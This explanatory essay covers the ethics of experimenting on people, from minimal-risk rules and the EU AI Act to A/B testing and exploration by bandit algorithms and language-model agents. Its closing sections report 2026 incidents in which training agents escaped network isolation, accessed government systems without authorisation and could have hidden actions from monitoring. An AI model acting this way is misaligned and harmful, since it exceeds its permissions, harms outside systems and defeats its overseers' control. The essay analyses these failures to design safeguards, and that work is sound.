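Under American research rules, much depends on whether a study has *minimal risk*. Section 46.102(j) of title 45 of the federal regulations, quoted in University of Nevada, Reno's *Research Risks*, requires that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort be "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Drawing a little blood from a healthy person meets this definition. According to CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, a board can waive or modify informed consent for some minimal-risk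 research, so people can lose their chance to refuse if the board reads the definition leniently.

The bank's probe of 100 loans probably fails this test. By the bank's own probabilities, each borrower has about a one in three chance of defaulting and ending up with a damaged credit record. Financial harm counts, at least under the University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy, which includes economic and social risks as well as physical ones. Many people borrow money in daily life, but few take out loans with such a high chance of default.

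The bank might reply that people in this band already run such risks because they borrow from more expensive lenders. CTSpedia notes that the definition doesn't specify whose daily life it means. If it means the participants' daily life, the bank would be allowed to expose them to more harm because they are already worse off, which is a good reason to use the general population as the standard. A board could still approve a probe that failed the test, after weighing the risk against the benefits to the borrowers and the value of the knowledge.

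The navigation app passes this test more easily. Suppose it diverts 100,000 trips a day to little-known roads, usually with a three-minute delay, which is ordinary for any driver. Suppose each diversion also adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious crash. That risk is tiny for one driver, but over 36.5 million diverted trips a year it would cause three or four extra serious crashes. Comparing each trip with one person's daily life leaves out this total. It also leaves out the residents of the side roads, who get the extra traffic whether or not they use the app.

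### Whom the rule binds

The American rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' version, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Some universities go further, such as the University of Washington, which uses the same definition of minimal risk for studies that no federal regulation covers.

The rule does not cover a bank that tests its own cut-off with its own money, though laws on lending and discrimination still apply. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, write that companies sometimes review such experiments internally but rarely put them through an ethics review. They also cite James Grimmelmann's warning about "IRB laundering", in which academics avoid their institutional review board (IRB) by working with a company that doesn't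 need one.

Extending the existing rules to companies would leave some ethical problems unresolved. Data & Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule* argues that research on large, linked datasets raises problems that don't fit easily into those rules. It also argues that any decision to include or exclude data science should be based on sound reasoning about the risk to people.

### What European law requires

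The European Union's AI Act regulates software according to its purpose, not who pays for the research. It lists *high-risk* uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a test programme that a public authority supervises.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July. Under the amended Act, a company may test an AI system in real-world conditions at any time before putting it on the market or into service, and must follow a real-world testing plan. The amendment extended such tests from the Act's listed uses to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. For other products, such as cars and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the European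 Commission before implementing it, and the company must agree its testing plan with an authority.

Article 60 also sets conditions on approval, duration and the reversibility of outcomes. A company planning a test will need the exact terms from the official text.

Article 61 governs consent, and the amendments left it unchanged. As Holistic AI's *Article 61* reproduces it, people must agree freely before the test begins, after the company has told them clearly about

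- the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause;
- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part;
- their right to refuse or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason and without suffering for it;
- how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's registration number and a contact for further information.

The company must date and document the consent and give each person a copy.

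The right to have the bank's decision reversed would help an applicant whom the software wrongly refused, because a loan officer could still approve the loan. It would do little for a borrower who defaulted, because cancelling the approval would not repair their credit record.

The main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, which isn't named in the delay, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to them. But the delayed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so lawyers could dispute how far the two articles apply to a test run today.

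Two kinds of exploration seem to fall outside these articles. Article 60 covers tests before a system is on the market, so it does not fit a bandit that keeps exploring after launch. An ordinary navigation app is probably not high-risk, since according to the amending regulation, software used only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience has no safety function. A lender might therefore need written consent from 100 borrowers, while a navigation app diverts 100,000 trips a day without asking for consent.

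### Is it worse to test a policy or to impose it?

For one week in January 2012, Facebook removed some of the positive or negative posts by friends from the news feeds of randomly chosen users. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the study, which covered 689,003 people, in 2014. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that the project did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal later published a statement of concern about the lack of consent.

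Critics held that Facebook had wronged its users by trying to alter their moods for research without asking them, however small the average effect. Defenders answered that Facebook's software always selects which posts people see, so users in the experiment got one selection instead of another. The company did already have the power to influence moods, but it doesn't follow that users had agreed to let researchers use that power on them.

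Defenders of experiments reply that companies and governments impose untested policies on everyone all the time. The journalist Jesse Singal asks why it would be acceptable to impose a policy on the whole population but not on half of it. In the Nautilus article *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Michelle Meyer, who studies public attitudes to experiments, says that rejecting randomised experiments leaves decisions to the intuitions of whoever runs a company or hospital.

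Suppose a hospital can choose between two procedures, one of which gives 2 percent of patients an infection and the other 3 percent, and nobody knows which is which. If the director picks one for all 10,000 patients a year, the hospital should expect 250 infections a year for as long as the choice stands. If it assigns patients at random for a year and then adopts the better procedure, it should expect 250 infections in the first year and 200 in each later year. Every patient in the first year has a 2.5 percent risk under either plan.

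The argument works only if the director has no reason to favour either procedure, so it doesn't justify deliberately exploring an action that looks worse. It also assumes that patients would otherwise have got one of the same two procedures. If they would have got an established third procedure, the comparison with an imposed policy no longer justifies the trial, and the hospital has to compare the trial with existing care.

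### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested how people judge adopting a policy and how they judge running an experiment to compare two policies. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the list on every doctor's badge, some that the director would hang it on posters, and some that the hospital would randomly assign patients to one method or the other and compare the results. Each participant rated how appropriate the decision was.

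Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants from three populations, covering nine subject areas. They found that people often approved of applying either of two policies to everyone but disapproved of an experiment comparing them.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *Experimentation Aversion* that the statistical analysis was faulty because different people had rated the two policies and the experiment. Suppose people rate everything from 1 to 5, and like an experiment exactly as much as the policy in it that they like less.

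| | Badges for all | Posters for all | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the participants | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The other half | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On average, the people in the table rate the experiment a full point below either policy. But none of them rates it below the policy they like less, so the gap reflects their dislike of that policy, not of experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues tested seven of the nine scenarios, and correcting for this removed the aversion in all seven.

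Asking the same people to rate all three options avoids this problem. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020; abstract in *Is randomization repugnant?*) did so in five preregistered studies, with the analysis fixed in advance. They again found that people often disapproved of an experiment despite approving of both policies. But in 2023 Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that the aversion did not appear to generalise.

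The studies in which each person rated every option are better evidence that some people object to experiments themselves. How many object probably depends on the scenario. None of these surveys can show whether the objectors are right. A company that expects objections also has a motive to keep its experiments secret, and secrecy would make the problem of consent worse.

### Who pays for what others learn

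Even a trial that everyone agrees to can distribute its burdens unfairly. In the earlier example with two arms, a website that tries each arm 300 times gives its first 600 visitors an average success rate of 55 percent, while the 9,400 who come later get nearly 60 percent. Regular visitors may recover their loss on later visits, but a person who applies for one loan in ten years probably won't.

Manish Raghavan and colleagues, in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on present ones. They also proved that, in contextual bandits with linear rewards, the presence of one group can reduce the rewards of another, and that in a certain sense no algorithm can avoid this.

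Data from more people does not necessarily help everyone. Suppose a navigation app uses UCB1 to choose between a motorway, where 80 percent of trips arrive on time, and a back road, where 70 percent do. Drivers from the west of the city can take either road, but drivers from the east can take only the motorway.

| | First 1,000 western trips sent by the back road | On-time arrivals lost |
|---|---|---|
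| Western drivers alone | about 250 | 25 |
| After 10,000 eastern trips on the motorway | about 910 | 91 |

These figures assume the observed averages stay close to the true rates. The eastern trips shrink the motorway's bonus almost to nothing, so the algorithm sends nearly all the western drivers down the back road until the back road's bonus shrinks too. If the eastern drivers could also have used the back road, they would already have done most of the exploring, and the western drivers would have benefited from their presence.

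A company can also distribute experiments unfairly by minimising the wrong loss. If the app's owner measures regret in revenue, experimenting on the people who spend least costs it the least.

### Remedies and their price

Asking for consent makes a trial slower and may bias it. If one applicant in ten agrees to take part, a bank that needs 100 borrowers has to ask 1,000. Those who agree may be unusually sure of repaying or unusually desperate for money, so their repayments are weak evidence about other applicants. People may also act differently when they know about a trial; drivers, for example, might ignore a route that they know may be experimental.

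Polonioli and colleagues cite Raquel Benbunan-Fich's proposal for a consent tool similar to website cookie notices. Such a tool would be easy to add, but many people dismiss cookie notices without reading them. Benbunan-Fich also proposes an independent board to educate users and receive their complaints, which would at least give someone other than the experimenter a say.

Limiting how often the system can experiment on any one person slows learning only a little when there are many users. If a million drivers each accept at most one diversion a month, the app can still run up to a million trials a month. The limit matters more on a rural road where the same thirty people drive every night, because the app might need years to learn about that road.

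Equal treatment of groups is harder to define. Suppose a website has 9,000 visitors from a large group and 1,000 from a small one, and tries a new design on 2 percent of each. Everyone has the same chance of being in the trial, but the website gets 180 results from the large group and 20 from the small one. Its estimate for the small group has three times the standard error of its estimate for the large one. To learn equally well about both, it would have to experiment on 18 percent of the small group, so each of its members would be nine times as likely to be exposed to the trial's risks.

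Polonioli and colleagues recommend four principles for such experiments: autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm and doing good. They acknowledge the objection that the principles aren't ranked for cases where they conflict. They suggest that companies monitor ethical limits alongside the business and technical measures they already track during a test. In this example, someone would still have to decide whether the limit should apply to each group's share of the trial or to the error in what the website learns about that group.

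Compensation moves part of the loss back to the experimenter. The bank could promise not to report defaults in the trial to credit agencies, which would remove much of the harm to borrowers. But some borrowers might then try less hard to repay, and the bank would no longer be measuring how people in this band repay an ordinary loan. It could keep the promise secret until the loans ended, but that would let borrowers worry about a penalty they would never face.

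Leaving vulnerable people out of trials protects them from bad experiments and is sometimes clearly right. But it also keeps the system from learning how to serve them, as happened with the applicants the bank refused for twenty years.

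## Exploration by language-model agents

The bank's software and the navigation app choose from a fixed list of actions using a rule that somebody wrote. A *language-model agent* instead uses a language model, which produces text one word or word fragment at a time, to read the task and the results so far and write out the next action. If that action is a command to other software, such as a web browser or a payment system, there may be no fixed list of actions. An operator then worries both that the agent will try too little to learn anything and that it will try something nobody had in mind.

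### Varied wording is not exploration

Language models usually involve some chance, so it is tempting to assume that they explore automatically. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment $i$ a score $z_i$, and software draws one with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always takes the fragment with the highest score.

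Suppose the model must answer "A" or "B", and A's score is higher by 7. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses B about 9 times in 10,000 decisions, and at 1.5 about 93 times. If the model writes out its reasoning first, much of the randomness affects the wording. A hundred samples could give a hundred different explanations that all end by choosing A.

Any trials of B depend on the model's scores for words, which need not reflect how uncertain the data leave us about B. A model at temperature zero can still explore deliberately if it notes in its reasoning that B has had only one trial and picks B for that reason. UCB similarly explores without randomness.

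The randomness is also hard to use in later analysis. To log the propensity of B, an analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all the explanations that end in B. Running the model 1,000 times on the same prompt gives an estimate, but if the probability is 9 in 10,000, B would come up only about once.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* shows that temperature can have little effect on exploration. With a basic prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4 never chose the best arm during the second half of the test in five of ten runs. At temperature 1, this happened in four of ten runs.

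### GPT-4 and the five buttons

That test offered the model five buttons. One gave a reward 60 percent of the time, and each of the others did so 40 percent of the time. The researchers put the history of presses and results in the prompt and asked for the next press, usually for 100 rounds. They tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs.

Only one set-up explored adequately. It gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's press count and average reward. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half in 3 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent for a greedy algorithm. The figure was 12 percent when GPT-4 received the raw history instead of the summary.

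In most of the other set-ups, the model settled on a button early and stayed with it. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button in more than 60 percent of 20 longer runs. In a few set-ups, the model never settled on a button. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button, for example, it never stopped pressing the best one, but it kept pressing the bad ones too and earned much less than standard bandit algorithms.

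### What newer models have changed

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. To test exploitation, they gave models the raw results for five arms and asked which had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially with long histories, which partly explains the earlier failures. In a revised version, GPT-5-mini answered every case correctly, so the old finding that a model needs the results added up for it no longer holds for simple bandits. But a model that can find the arm with the best average may still be greedy and always choose that arm.

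Exploitation remains difficult for language models when the best action depends on features of the case. In one test with text descriptions and non-linear rewards, an ordinary linear regression chose correctly about 70 percent of the time, and every set-up of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration in larger spaces. Each model had a fixed number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the best node in a tree, or the settings that satisfied the most hidden conditions. Each task contained traps, which are mediocre answers that are easy to find early. The paper compared the models with rules a few lines long, such as querying points spread across the curve and then searching near the best one. The table gives the average score with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum.

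| Task | GPT-5, one run | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 queries | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hidden conditions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Splitting the budget can help a searcher that commits too early, but not an ideal one, which could make the same 48 queries in a single run. If a run of 48 queries succeeds 20 percent of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 10 percent, at least one of four short runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. GPT-5's large gain on the tree fits this explanation.

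GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so these scores may understate its ability. However, more reasoning did not reliably help its smaller versions. On the hidden curve, it raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 0.77 to 0.58.

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that language models' choices can depend on what the arms are called, a problem ordinary bandit algorithms cannot have. They gave models three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the arms' names. In the version without noise, one trial of each arm is enough to find the best. They scored regret from 0, for always taking the best arm, to 1, for always taking the worst. UCB1, an ordinary bandit algorithm, scored 0.15 whatever the names.

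In a task about recommending clothes, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 1.00 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.90 when the worst arm was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest". When the names were swapped, they scored 0.00 and 0.01. The names act like a very confident prior, which reduces the number of trials a model needs when the prior is right but also keeps it from running the trials that could correct a wrong one.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly matched UCB1, even with misleading names. This weakens the older claim that language models rarely explore properly without special help, although three arms without noise are a much easier test than five noisy buttons. Gemini's worst score was 0.56, on clothing descriptions that pointed to the wrong item. Austin and colleagues suggest the model may rely more on names as tasks become harder.

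OLMo and Qwen were also much more likely to try another arm after a negative reward than after a positive one. Subtracting 100 from every reward can make positive rewards negative without changing which arm is best, so an operator who reports results as losses instead of profits could unintentionally change how much an agent explores.

These results are only a rough guide because each condition had just ten runs. Neither 2026 paper tested a leading model at full reasoning effort, so early commitment may already be less of a problem in the strongest systems.

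### Three remedies

A language model can propose actions and leave the choice among them to a bandit algorithm. Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick 10 films for each of 943 users from a list of 1,682, then ran UCB1 on those 10 for 1,000 rounds. UCB1 earned a total reward of about 735 with Mistral-7B's picks and about 672 with Qwen-2.5's, against 570 with films picked at random. UCB1's guarantee still holds, but only relative to the best film on the model's list. If the model leaves out a better action, the system never tries it, and regret relative to that action grows linearly. A longer list is less likely to omit a better action, but UCB1 needs more trials to find the best one on it. With 19 films, the total for Mistral's picks fell to 675.

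*Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2026) describes a different division of labour, in which the language model suggests how much to explore as conditions change. Models often stop exploring too early, so an operator should probably set a minimum exploration rate that the model can't lower.

**Training on good exploration.** *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of two small Qwen models, some on worked examples of UCB's calculations and others by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The trained models had about the same average regret as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in tests six times as long as their training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early. Some of those rewarded for copying UCB did better than it on average because they gave up sooner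 on arms that started badly. An operator who looked only at average regret would miss the early abandonment. Fan and Glynn gave a similar warning about optimised bandit algorithms.

**A summary in the prompt** takes the fewest resources of the remedies, and it helped GPT-4 with the five buttons. JafariRaviz and colleagues replaced the history with a summary several times during each run of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With the best number of summaries for each task, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on the hidden curve, from 0.71 to 0.82 on the tree and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the hidden conditions. Some of this gain may have come from advice, since the summary for the curve identified unexplored stretches and included a question about whether the search was stuck.

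Someone must also decide what a summary should count. The choice is obvious with five buttons, but with thousands of kinds of case, each action may have only one or two results per kind. Harris and Slivkins therefore grouped similar cases. This worked well for GPT-4 on a small problem, but on a larger one with five arms, GPT-4o chose correctly at most about 60 percent of the time.

When the possible actions can be listed, the outside algorithm is the best choice, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's reasoning and, if it randomises, it can log exact propensities. None of the three remedies limits what an agent can do with software tools.

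### Agents that left the trial

A bandit algorithm can choose only from a fixed set of arms, which limits the harm from exploring. In 2026, agents at several AI companies, most prominently OpenAI, acted outside the set of options intended for them.

In July, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face became public. OpenAI traces the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. The model's agents were mostly supposed to work in isolation, and many training environments allowed neither internet access nor contact between agents. However, a shared message board emerged during training runs in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the incident also involved four other services. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its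 safeguards, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

Other incidents became known later. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an agent researching public spending on medicines entered an Australian government portal without authorisation on 18 June and opened some private files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes agents that found access keys at the Department of Education, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. US officials said the agents obtained no non-public information.

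On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

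A risk estimate for such a trial usually assumes that the agent stays within certain bounds. The estimate should instead allow for the chance that it doesn't:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{stays in bounds}) + \Pr(\text{leaves bounds}).$$

Suppose a run carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harm if the agent stays in bounds, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent leaves them. The total chance of harm could then be as high as about 1 in 1,000, and making the trial safer inside the bounds hardly lowers that limit. Over 10,000 runs, the company should expect the agent to leave its bounds about ten times. A hard cap on the damage also fails if it relies on the same bounds.

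The chance of escape is hard to measure because the monitor may not detect every escape. If it misses half of them, the upper limit after a clean record is twice what the rule of three gives. OpenAI found earlier cases of outside access that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Some alerts were misread as failed attempts because the agent didn't get the information it was searching for, although its requests had already reached outside services.

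### Exploration, reward-seeking or a bad set-up?

Accounts of these incidents differ on the cause. The Straits Times attributes September's internet access to a configuration error, which suggests that engineers should fix the network. Mediafax describes the agent's task, which was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. An outside chatbot might have known the answer. On this reading, the agent was pursuing its task, and perhaps the reward for completing it, by a route that nobody had effectively ruled out.

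Neither account shows that the agent acted partly to learn something for later use, which is what exploration means here. Exploration could still play a part in training. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries many sequences of actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward, so training may reinforce a forbidden route that once led to a right answer.

These explanations can all be true, since a fault can open a route, the task can make it useful, and training can make agents use it habitually. Researchers could learn more by leaving a harmless decoy route open in a sealed environment and checking whether agents still use it when it can't improve their score. OpenAI seems to think the problem goes beyond network settings, since it also plans further alignment work and won't resume training the model involved in September's incident.

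### A stated risk for an agent with tools

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to find cheaper settings for its servers. Before the trial, the shop could write down the following limits.

| Part of the statement | In this trial | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read usage records and resize six test servers | Incidents show the danger of gaps; OpenAI has since limited the outside addresses its agents can look up |
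| Read-only or simulated trials first | For a week, the agent only writes recommendations | Proposal, based on shadow running |
| Reversible steps | Old settings return after an hour unless someone confirms the change | Proposal |
| Spending limit | 200 in total | Proposal, based on the logic of a hard cap |
| Log | A separate program records every request, including refused ones | Outside reviewers found a way for agents to avoid monitoring |
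| A person's approval | Required for any change to a live server, or above 50 | Proposal |

The incidents are evidence that these limits need to be enforced outside the model, since written instructions and intended isolation failed. They don't show that the full set of limits would have prevented the harm, or where the shop should set its spending or approval levels.

The permission "may use public information" would have allowed the agents to read the Securities and Exchange Commission's data, but the list also has to say where an agent may send what it reads. Read-only access can also cause harm, because an agent that reads a stray password can use it later, and every request to an outside website affects someone else's system. Some steps that look small, such as posting a file publicly, can't be reversed.

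The spending limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. If each of 1,000 copies may spend 200, the real limit is 200,000. The shop should also apply the approval threshold to everything spent since the last approval. Otherwise, with a threshold of 50, an agent could spend 400 without approval by making ten purchases of 40. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, as it does when it asks a mentor.

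The agent must not be able to interfere with the log. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported in October that agents could have used a flaw in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

Having a person watch the log is not enough to stop a trial quickly. In the September incident, the monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 90 actions in 15 minutes and 900 in two and a half hours. Software that suspends the agent at the first alert would prevent most of those actions, but it would also suspend the agent for some false alarms. Starting with one agent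 instead of hundreds, as in a staged release, would also reduce the harm done before anyone reacts.

The shop should also test the limits before relying on them. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own defences. Such a test can lower the estimated chance of escape, but only for agents about as capable as those that ran it, so the shop would need to repeat it whenever it switched to a stronger model.
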